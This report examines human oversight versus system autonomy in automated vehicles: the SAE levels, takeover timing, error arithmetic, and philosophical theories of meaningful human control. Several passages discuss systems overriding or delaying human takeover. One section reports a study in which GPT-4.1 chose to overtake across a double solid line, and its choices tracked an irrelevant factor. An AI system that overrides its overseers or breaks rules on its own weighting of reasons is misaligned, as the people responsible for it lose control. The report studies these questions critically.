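# Human Oversight and System Autonomy in Automated Vehicles: Where They Complement Each Other and Where They Conflict

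## Who can hold authority over an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software can do some or all of the driving. Some systems keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver watches, and others carry passengers across a city with nobody in the driver's seat. People are involved in both cases. A driver can take the wheel, staff in a distant office can advise a stuck vehicle, a police officer can wave it past a crash, its manufacturer decides where it may operate, and a regulator can demand an account of what went wrong. Human oversight here means any arrangement by which people monitor, instruct, correct, stop or answer for an automated vehicle. System autonomy means the range of driving decisions the vehicle makes and carries out without human approval. Oversight can make an autonomous vehicle safer, but oversight and autonomy can also interfere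 with each other.

Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, distinguish authority, which is what a person or a system may do, from responsibility, which is what an actor must account for. On the road, a person can easily have one without much of the other. A passenger with an emergency stop lever has some authority but almost no responsibility, while a driver who must answer for a car that failed without warning has responsibility but almost no authority.

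### The SAE levels

Engineers usually sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, and this report uses the 2021 edition. The easiest way to understand the levels is to ask who must act when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who steers, brakes and accelerates | Who watches the road | Who must act when something goes wrong | What happens if the person wants to drive |
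|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | The person is already driving |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver | System yields at once |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | System yields at once |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready to take over | System yields at once |
| 4 | System, within stated conditions | System | System | System may delay |
| 5 | System, wherever a typical driver could cope | System | System | System may delay |

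At Level 2, which this text calls driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed but cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to supervise throughout and spot errors unaided. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task. The person in a Level 3 car may stop watching the road but must still respond to a takeover request, the signal that a human must resume driving within a set time (SAE International's term is "request to intervene"). SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without having listened for it. At Level 4 the occupant can be asleep. The system may still prompt someone to drive, for instance because the motorway is about to end, but if nobody responds it brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which you must drive if prompted "to maintain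 safety" (Level 3) from trips on which you must drive if prompted "to reach your destination" (Level 4).

A Level 3 system must hand over control as soon as its user asks, because the user is the backup for failures that the system may not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system doesn't need this backup, so it may delay the handover. SAE International gives the examples of a car in a tight curve and a car in a high-speed convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage safely. Designers may even prevent the user from taking over during a failure, to reduce the risk of a crash.

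The levels are a limited guide to who is really in charge. Each level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 feature is engaged is still, by definition, the person who must take over, because the level specifies who is supposed to act, not whether that person can. Similarly, a prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

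### Where the system may drive, and how it stops

Every system at Levels 1 to 4 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the manufacturer designed it to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The domain can matter as much as the level. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago because so little can happen there, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

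Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to monitor their operating limits and stay within them, which takes some judgement. If lane markings fade for a short stretch, a Level 3 system may be able to keep driving by relying on its map and the vehicle ahead. If they stay faded, it issues a takeover request, so the system itself decides when a human is needed.

When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should end up in a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. At Level 3, the person decides whether and how to reach it. Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves if the person ignores a request to take over, though they may do so in the middle of a lane. A Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, whether by pulling onto the shoulder, returning to a depot or stopping where it is. Depending on the circumstances, stopping in a traffic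 lane may be the safest available option for the passengers, even if it blocks an ambulance behind them.

### The people, and the time they have

Before a trip, the driver checks the vehicle and decides whether to switch the system on. During the trip, the driver may have to take over, and the time available to respond depends on the level of automation. At Level 2 there may be no warning. At Level 3 the system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to take over, but SAE International sets no exact figure. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites earlier research showing that a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds lets a driver take over comfortably. A warning of three or four seconds could meet the Level 3 definition but would be too short for a driver who needs 8 to 10 seconds.

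Remote staff do several different jobs. Before a trip, a dispatcher checks that a driverless vehicle is ready and puts it into service. During the trip, staff may provide remote assistance, answering questions or suggesting a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself, or they may do remote driving, steering, braking and accelerating the vehicle directly. A remote driver has no more time to react than a driver in the seat, and connection delay takes up some of that time. An assistant can often take longer because the vehicle can wait. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to go on. SAE International sets no response time for this work, but in practice the traffic waiting behind the vehicle limits how long an assistant can take.

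Police officers and firefighters act during the trip, from outside the vehicle, and usually without having chosen to deal with an automated vehicle. Their legal authority may be clear, but they can exercise it over the vehicle only indirectly. An officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver under the SAE definitions, and only creates a condition that the system has to sense and interpret. Officers and firefighters can also go through the fleet's operator, whose functions can include answering to police and emergency services while vehicles are in use. SAE International gives no time limit here either, so the time available depends on the emergency, and a firefighter may have only seconds.

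Manufacturers do most of their work before a trip begins. They have months or years to decide the level of automation, the operational design domain and the proper use of each feature. During a trip, they influence the vehicle only through those decisions. Afterwards, they can study failures and change the software.

Regulators also act mainly before and after trips. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, recommended in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that public authorities keep updating and randomising the test scenarios that vehicles must pass, since manufacturers could otherwise tune a vehicle to a known list. The ITF also wants mandatory reports of safety-relevant incidents, with data on the distance driven and the surroundings. A count of crashes means little without that data. Regulators have far more time than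 a driver or a firefighter, but they depend on others to tell them what happened.

Another kind of authority, deciding whether, when and where to travel, falls outside SAE International's definition of the driving task. Passengers and dispatchers keep this authority even at Level 5, although a fleet operator may automate parts of it for purposes the operator sets.

### Complementarity and four kinds of conflict

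Complementarity exists when a human and a system perform better together than either would alone. This strict test comes from research on AI in general. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference in average performance in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Combinations improved on the better of the two when that was the human, but did worse when it was the AI.

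In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone (g = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed that comparison. Results were better where the human and the AI divided the work, but the researchers treat this finding as exploratory and do not claim that dividing the work caused the improvement. They checked the automated pipeline only on small samples.

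It is unclear how far these findings apply to driving. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. A supervising driver has much less time to think and is watching a machine that is already acting. The test itself still applies well, and a supervised car passes it only if it is safer than both the same car without the supervisor and the same person driving without the system. Comparing it only with the human driver is easier, but doesn't show whether the supervisor makes the car safer.

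Oversight and autonomy can fail to complement each other in at least four ways:

- Command conflict: human and system issue incompatible commands at the same time, as when a driver swerves around a cyclist and the lane-keeping system steers back.
- Attention conflict: reliable automation erodes the attention or skill that oversight needs, as when a driver, after months without an error, is reading a message when the car fails to brake.
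- Capacity conflict: vehicles need more human decisions than the available people can give in time, as when a burst water main closes a junction and forty vehicles call on five remote assistants.
- Responsibility conflict: a person answers for an outcome that he or she could not in practice control, as when a driver faces charges over a crash that began one second after the warning.

The four labels are this report's own, but the problems behind them are familiar to researchers. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, observe that keeping people able to intervene becomes harder as automation and system complexity increase. Responsibility conflict is close to the concern behind meaningful human control, the view that a system is under control if it responds to relevant human reasons and its conduct can be traced to a responsible person. The conflicts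 can also worsen one another. For example, a driver who has stopped paying attention is more likely to grab the wheel at the wrong moment.

### When oversight reduces errors

A little arithmetic shows when a human overseer is worth having. Take a single situation, such as a car approaching a junction. Let p be the chance that the system errs, h the chance that a human corrects the error, and f the chance that a human spoils a correct decision. Without oversight, the chance of a wrong outcome is p. With oversight there are two routes to a wrong outcome. Either the system errs and the human fails to correct it, which has probability p × (1 − h), or the system is right and the human spoils its decision, which has probability (1 − p) × f. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, oversight helps only if the sum of these two is smaller than p, and that simplifies to

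p × h > (1 − p) × f

The left side is the chance of a rescue and the right side the chance of a spoiled decision.

Suppose the system errs in 1% of situations (p = 0.01), and the human corrects 80% of those errors (h = 0.8) but wrongly overrides 0.1% of the system's correct decisions (f = 0.001). Oversight then prevents errors in 0.8% of situations and introduces them in about 0.1%, which cuts the chance of a wrong outcome from 1% to about 0.3%. Now suppose a much better system and a less alert human, with p = 0.0001, h = 0.5 and f unchanged. Oversight prevents errors in only 0.005% of situations but still introduces them in about 0.1%, so wrong outcomes become roughly ten times as common as they would be if the human did nothing. All of these numbers are illustrative and were not measured on the road.

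Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a laboratory experiment with a similar result. An AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying images of birds, so p was 0.27 in each task. Without the AI, people scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With it, they scored 69% on the reviews, so they spoiled four more of the AI's answers in every hundred than they corrected. On the birds they scored 90%, correcting seventeen more in every hundred than they spoiled. The researchers hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

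Treating both kinds of mistake as equally harmful is a strong assumption for driving. If the human's typical mistake is a needless stop and the system's is hitting a pedestrian, each system error the human corrects should count for much more than each correct decision the human spoils. In the second example, the conclusion reverses once an uncorrected system error does more than about twenty times as much harm as a spoiled decision. That may well be true when the human brakes gently, but it is less plausible when the human swerves suddenly at speed.

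Another complication is that h depends on p. When a better system lowers p, it also lowers h, which is how attention conflict appears in the formula. Bloomfield and colleagues explain why a test driver may become less effective as the vehicle improves. People are poor at continuous monitoring, come to treat signs of danger as probable false alarms, and lose track of the situation in which they would have to intervene. Engineers also fix the errors that test drivers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that test drivers find hard to notice.

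Distraction probably lowers h further. In a driving simulator study that Merat and Louw describe, the automation failed without warning. Drivers who had been doing a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift took longer to regain control, and left their lane more often, than when their only task had been to read words on road signs. Merat and Louw also warn about f, because safety may suffer when a human takes over a task the system is handling well. They suggest that people should have less authority after long periods of automation, and they ask whether a properly functioning system should hand control to an impaired driver who requests it. A Level 4 system that delays a handover in a tight curve is already a partial answer, because the delay is meant to keep f low.

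When the system asks a human only in doubtful situations, p becomes the error rate in the situations it flags, which can be far higher than the rate over all driving. Suppose the overall rate is still one error in 10,000, as in the second example, but the system flags one situation in 1,000 and half of its errors fall among those. Within the flagged situations, p is then 0.05. With h and f as before, the left side is 0.025 and the right side about 0.001, so the same human who did harm as a constant supervisor now helps. The overall chance of a wrong outcome drops by about a quarter. It cannot drop by more than half, however good the human is, because the other half of the errors occur in situations the system did not flag. If the system flags too many situations, p falls again, the queue for human answers grows and capacity conflict sets in.

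The formula covers only people who intervene during a trip. Manufacturers and regulators try to lower p by correcting software or keeping a vehicle off roads it handles badly. They cannot override a correct decision at a particular junction, but their mistakes can raise p across an entire fleet at once.

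## Philosophical arguments for and against keeping humans in control

Counting errors can show when a human overseer makes a vehicle safer, but not what it would mean for people to stay in control of a vehicle that nobody is steering, or whether they should. Some philosophers think a vehicle can do all of its own driving and still be under human control, as long as it stands in the right relation to the people responsible for it. Others think that the better these vehicles drive, the weaker anyone's claim to overrule them becomes.

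### Control without a driver

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what that required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one that would cover cars as well as weapons.

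Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful human control requires more than a human in the loop. A person whose only job is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but may lack the information or the options to exercise any judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from an account of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug can stop someone from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make the process somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

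Tracking means that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". A system with a good record still fails this requirement if its behaviour would not change when those reasons change. For example, a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies was really detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that gives way to pedestrians only on painted crossings has the same defect, because it tracks the paint rather than the person, who is the reason for stopping.

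Tracing requires that at least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system understMands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. The model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable of a responsible choice at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people, so if a driver could not have prevented a crash, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

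Neither condition requires a person to be driving. The relevant reasons may be those of legislators or designers as well as passengers, and the person with the necessary understanding may have finished work on the vehicle years before the trip. On this account, control in the moral sense does not depend on being near the vehicle when it acts. Road design can also provide part of that control. If a vehicle cannot deal safely with cyclists, planners could keep it under meaningful human control by giving it a separate lane.

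The theory allows that a system can be under meaningful human control without being good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it and is culpable for that reason.

### Proximal and distal reasons

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) offers a way to sort them, starting from the psychologist John Michon's model of driving, which has three levels: strategic planning (where to go), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). In this model, people who choose only a destination have some control of the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object that such people may be "holding very loose reins" on processes they don't understand. They also want to include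 people other than the driver, and reasons such as laws and social norms.

Their scale runs from proximal reasons, which are simple and explain a vehicle's behaviour directly, to distal reasons, which are more complex and shape behaviour through the more proximal ones. The intention to steer left is proximal, the plan to get home is more distal, and a traffic law is more distal still. A reason's position is relative to other reasons and doesn't depend on physical distance or delay. Someone on Earth who steers a rover around a crater on Mars acts on a proximal reason, even if the rover responds 14 minutes later.

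Suppose an automated car is following a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, which it may not legally cross. The reasons might line up like this, with the most proximal at the top:

| Reason | Who typically has it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left now | An occupant with access to the controls | Crossing the line |
| Get past the cyclist | An occupant | Crossing the line |
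| Arrive on time | The passenger | Crossing the line |
| Obey the road marking | The road authority and the legislature | Staying behind |
| Spare people harm and distress | Society, including the cyclist | Depends on oncoming traffic and on how the cyclist feels about being followed |

A reason's place on the scale shows how directly it bears on behaviour, not how much it matters. To settle conflicts, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the system should act on the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. In the cyclist case, the road marking is more distal than the passenger's wish to get past, so the car stays behind. But suppose that being followed distresses the cyclist, and that sparing people distress is more distal than obeying road markings. Obeying the marking then conflicts with a more distal reason, so the car may cross the line. The rule gives a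 clear answer only after somebody has decided where each reason belongs on the scale.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that sometimes the reasons for two options leave neither one better, without making them equally good. His example, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A minute of the passenger's time, the comfort of a cyclist and a breach of traffic law may be just as hard to rank. If so, overtaking the cyclist and staying behind might both be proper responses to the reasons, and engineers would have no single right answer to test against.

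Excluding bad reasons doesn't help much. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are those that actually count in favour of an action, whatever motivates the user. A car built that way would refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But Kozlovski points out that it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino, although it seems the car should not interfere with that choice. Good reasons can also be as hard to rank as any others.

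The scale is more useful for showing what a car can lack even when it responds to the driver's controls. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing its path, and the driver died. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that the car was responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. It was not responsive to his more distal reason of arriving safely. Its sensors missed the lorry. It also could not recognise that the driver was unable to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane after he failed to react to its warnings.

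### Choosing a trajectory by human reasons

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, addresses how to turn the tracking condition into vehicle behaviour. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) outlines the approach that Suryana and other Delft researchers developed in two 2025 papers. The researchers identify the people with a stake in a manoeuvre, state each person's reasons and build them into a formal model. The vehicle then selects the trajectory (a path with speeds attached) that best reflects those reasons. Because the model explicitly includes the people and their reasons, an investigator can trace the vehicle's choice back to them.

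Suryana and others interviewed experts on automated vehicles from several disciplines to find out which reasons matter. They identified 13 categories of reasons, including safety, rule compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness and social appropriateness. The experts also considered a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a double solid line and an empty opposite lane. A clear majority recommended overtaking, although the law forbids it.

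An invented example shows how scoring can work. Suppose that both manoeuvres are safe, and that each gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it serves each person's reasons:

| Trajectory | Road authority: legality | Passenger: progress | Cyclist: comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overtake across the line | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Let w be the weight on legality, and let the passenger and the cyclist share the remaining weight equally. Staying behind then scores w + 0.25 × (1 − w), and overtaking scores 0.9 × (1 − w). Overtaking scores higher whenever w is below about 0.394, so the car breaks the law when w is 0.39 but stays behind when w is 0.40, by 0.55 to 0.54. Whoever picks the weight therefore has a great deal of control over what the car does, and it is far from obvious that a software engineer has the authority to decide how much a traffic law should count.

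The method also depends on modular software, in which engineers can access the intermediate steps between perceiving a scene and acting on it. End-to-end models do not give engineers this access.

### Testing whether a model responds to reasons

Vision-language models take in images and text and reply in text. Such a model can recommend a manoeuvre and give a sensible explanation, but the explanation may have had no influence on the decision. Suryana and colleagues designed CARE-Drive to test models by changing the reasons in the prompt and checking whether the decision changes with them.

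The test was based on a real video in which a Tesla followed a cyclist for a long time without crossing a double solid line. GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions received a simulated view of such a scene, with speeds and distances, and had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. In the first test, the opposite lane was empty and the car had been following for 24 seconds. Some prompts contained only the task, while others added the 13 categories of reason, with instructions to always put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the remaining reasons against each other. Each version ran 30 times.

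None of the models overtook when the prompt left out the reasons. When it included them, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options. The smallest model never overtook in more than 11 runs. Adding the reasons clearly affected the decisions, but the close match with the experts is less impressive because the researchers chose the model and prompt that agreed with the experts most often.

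They then put an oncoming car in the scene and varied five things: the time to collision with that car, whether another vehicle was waiting behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following, and how much explanation the model could write. That made 120 combinations with 30 runs each, or 3,600 decisions. From a logistic regression, a standard way of modelling yes-or-no outcomes, they estimated how each change would affect the chance of overtaking:

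| Condition | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1.7 seconds to collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following, unlimited explanation | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to collision | 74.3% |
| A vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| A passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | 11.9% (no significant difference) |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model responded to the safety margin as it should, but it responded to the passenger's hurry in the wrong direction and did not respond to the length of the delay. The last row is the most worrying, because the length of an explanation is no reason for or against overtaking, yet it had the largest effect, cutting the odds by a factor of about 65.

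It also creates a practical problem. In the earlier runs, GPT-4.1 took an average of 17 to 20 seconds to answer when its explanation could be any length and 4 to 6 seconds when it had to be brief. An oncoming car 8.5 seconds away would have passed before the slower answer arrived. So the model was sensitive to several reasons only when it answered too late to use them. When it answered in time, it almost never overtook with a car coming, which may well be the right decision. The experts had recommended overtaking when the opposite lane was empty, so it is odd that Suryana and colleagues count a 93% overtaking rate with an oncoming car as agreement with expert judgement.

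When the researchers connected the model to a driving simulator, using the brief format, it overtook on an empty road and stayed behind when a car was coming. This is sensible, but it shows sensitivity to only one reason. The researchers do not claim to have shown that reasons caused the decisions. The model may have weighed the 13 categories, or it may have taken the prompt's repeated mentions of trade-offs as a hint that breaking the rule was acceptable. They left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of access and cost, so current models may behave differently.

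### The case against letting people take over

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue the opposing case in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017). They expect systems that rely on human supervision to be dangerous in the hands of ordinary drivers, and they think it unethical to sell driverless vehicles that are less safe than human drivers. But once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, they think manual driving should be illegal. Anyone who still drove would then be doing something comparable to drunk driving, because they would be exposing others to an easily avoidable danger.

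Extended from manual driving to taking over from an automated system, the argument needs four premises:

1. The automated vehicle is, on average, less dangerous to others than a human driver.
2. It is wrong to expose others to a higher risk when a safer way of making the trip is readily available.
3. A human who takes over brings the risk back up to the level of human driving.
4. Whoever drives more safely on average should also decide in unusual situations.

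Premise 1 needs evidence from the conditions it is meant to cover. The crash record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is good evidence about the roads and conditions in which Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence about a snowy mountain pass. The comparison with "a human driver" also obscures how much drivers vary. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a vehicle that is safer than average may still be less safe than the careful driver it replaces.

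Premise 2 is a moral claim and seems too strong. Most countries allow learner drivers and old cars without modern safety features on the road, although both increase the risk to everyone else. Drunk driving is illegal because the risk is intolerably high, but it doesn't follow that every risk above the minimum is wrong. Sparrow and Howard's defenders can answer that whether a risk is tolerable depends on the alternatives. If a much safer car is cheap and available, the pleasure of driving is a poor excuse for endangering a child on a crossing. That seems right when the difference in risk is large, but a ban on driving needs further argument when the difference is small.

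Premise 3 treats a single intervention like a whole trip of manual driving. Someone who takes over because a road worker is waving a flag may be much safer than the system at that moment, while someone who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel may be far more dangerous than an ordinary driver who was watching all along. Attention conflict makes inattentive takeovers more likely as the automation improves, so the premise is often true, but because of the driver's inattention and not because humans drive worse on average.

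Premise 4 rests on a mistake about averages. Suppose that in a million driving situations, a thousand of them unusual, the system makes 50 errors in the ordinary situations and 50 in the unusual ones. A human would make 280 errors in the ordinary situations but only 20 in the unusual ones. The system makes a third as many errors overall, 100 compared with 300, but letting the human decide in the unusual situations would reduce the total to 70.

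Letting people take over reduces errors only if they, or the system, can tell which situations are unusual. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people also take over needlessly in 1% of ordinary situations, and that 1% of those hurried takeovers end in an error. That adds about 100 errors and brings the total to roughly 170, well above what the system would have produced alone. So premise 4 is false, but a weaker version of Sparrow and Howard's conclusion still holds. People should not be free to take over whenever they like unless they, or the system, can recognise the situations in which a human does better.

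Human control can also be limited rather than banned. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a driver called Lucy who asks to drive her automated car home herself. The car gives her control. A few minutes later it detects an obstruction ahead, and when Lucy doesn't slow down, it takes control back. Lucy gets most of what she wanted, and the automated system still protects the people on the road ahead. But if Lucy has seen something that the sensors have missed, her commands and the car's may conflict at the worst moment.

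Even if all four premises were true, they would be reasons to remove the steering wheel, not to give up human control as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven understand it. A car without a wheel could still respond to traffic law and to its passengers' plans, and its manufacturer could still understand it and answer for it. Both sides can therefore agree that occupants should lose some proximal control, but they still have to settle who controls the vehicle when the occupants don't.

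### Control and automation as separate dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture and picks the moment. Shneiderman rejects the view that more automation always means less human control, which the SAE levels encourage because the driver has less to do at each higher level. If that view were correct, regulators would have to trade one off against the other.

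The camera works so well because the person and the software decide different things. But a car has only one steering angle. When the driver's and the system's commands conflict, one has to prevail, or the car follows a blend that neither chose. For one decision at a given moment, more control for one party does mean less for the other. Shneiderman accepts that sometimes only the machine can act in time, and he classifies airbags as high in automation and low in human control.

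Shneiderman's claim holds if it is about a whole trip or the whole arrangement of people around a vehicle. A passenger can choose the destination and a regulator can set the speed limit while the car does all the steering. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue differently for a similar conclusion, saying that less human driving can go together with more human control when technical and institutional infrastructure provides that control. They would probably not accept Shneiderman's description of the airbag. Nobody can intervene in the milliseconds before it inflates, but engineers decide beforehand what sort of impact should trigger it. If the airbag responds to the right reasons and those engineers answer for it, it could be under meaningful human control.

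Human control and system autonomy are not fully independent. A regulator who forbids every crossing of a solid line gains control over the vehicle and takes a decision away from it. But the car can still act without waiting for anyone's approval, so a strict rule reduces its autonomy less than requiring a human to confirm each manoeuvre. In an emergency, a decision made in advance may be the only kind of human control available.

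### Can a distant designer really be in control?

The standard for meaningful human control seems too easy to meet. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, accept that an engineer who developed a piece of software, or a policymaker who regulated its use, may count as exercising control over the vehicle. A company could then claim meaningful human control over its whole fleet by pointing to a conscientious engineer in an office, even though a cyclist in front of the car would have no more influence over it than before.

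The defenders' reply rests on tracing, which requires more than formally assigning responsibility to someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so it is outside meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see the same pattern in cars. A manufacturer may know the limits of its system and of human drivers, yet use terms and conditions to pass responsibility to customers, who accept it while overestimating the car, themselves or both.

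Tracing is also about preventing harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent it, so appointing somebody to take the blame afterwards is not enough. They add that designers must not make it unduly hard for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. This is meant to rule out what critics call a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't control.

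The reply deals with sham responsibility, but a sincere designer poses a harder problem. She may understand the vehicle and accept responsibility for it, yet be asleep when it drives towards a fire hose. Defenders of the theory can say that such a vehicle fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the firefighters' reasons. This is fair, but it depends on which reasons count as relevant and how reliably the vehicle must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree. A claim that a vehicle is under meaningful human control therefore means little unless it specifies whose reasons the vehicle tracks and how well. Whether people in the car feel in control is a separate question, which researchers studied in a 2026 driving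 experiment.

### How far present vehicles and rules fall short

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) write in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* that current practice on the road, regulation and vehicle design all fall short of this standard, and that these failings have already led to accidents. Most of their detailed findings come from a workshop with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government.

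The experts thought drivers' control over Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles is often not meaningful. Many drivers trust the system too much, and some don't know which mode the car is in. Driving tests still focus on ordinary vehicle control and do little to prepare people to supervise automation. Manufacturers often overstate what their systems can do. Many vehicles have no adequate backup when the human fails. In the theory's terms, most of these are failures of tracing, because the person accountable for the driving lacks the knowledge or ability to control it. The experts also warned that legal liability doesn't establish who is really responsible.

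They also complained about regulators, saying that policies are vague, that authorities interpret them differently, and that competition pushes companies to release higher levels of automation before the rules are ready. Calvert and Zgonnikov add that regulators used to approve a machine and license its driver separately, but the machine now has driving behaviour of its own, which authorities need ways to evaluate.

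The workshop had only eleven participants, and they had just heard a presentation on meaningful human control, which may have influenced what they noticed. Calvert and Zgonnikov caution that the workshop's statements are not necessarily their own views. They also describe Level 3 as requiring constant vigilance from the driver, which is more than SAE International requires. Responding to a takeover request in time may still be too much to expect of drivers. A longer warning could help with that, but no amount of warning would make constant vigilance realistic.

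The experts proposed assessing drivers repeatedly and training them in simulators, as airline pilots are trained, rather than only warning them to pay attention. They also proposed that safety certification continue after a vehicle goes on sale. It would have to cover software updates, because an update can suddenly change how a car drives after its owner has learned what to expect from it.

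## Sharing the steering and handing it back

A driver and an automated system can divide the steering of a car through traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time and control passes back and forth, or shared control, in which both steer at once. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew this distinction in 1978. The most prominent form of shared control in cars is haptic shared control, in which a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the wheel stays linked to the road wheels. The driver feels the force and can go along with it or push back. A warning beep is not shared control, because the driver still does all the steering.

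One car can use both shared and traded control for different tasks, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) explain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. A driver might share the steering with the car while adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, handles the speed alone.

### One lane change under each design

Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The driver wants to move left, but the system plans to stay in lane.

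Under traded control, the system stops steering once the driver turns the wheel with more than a small threshold force. Their commands conflict for a fraction of a second before the driver has full control. But if the system resumes when the driver's grip relaxes, and its plan still puts the car in the right-hand lane, it will steer back and the conflict can start again. Designers can prevent this by requiring the driver to press a button to restart the system, but then some drivers will forget to press it and think the system is steering when it isn't.

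Under shared control, the driver feels the wheel resist when the system is steering the other way. If the driver turns the wheel left with a torque of 3 newton metres and the system turns it right with 1, the car moves left as if the driver had applied 2. To override the system, the driver has to apply more torque than it does, and keep applying it until the system's plan changes. A hesitant driver may end up straddling two lanes, which neither the driver nor the system planned.

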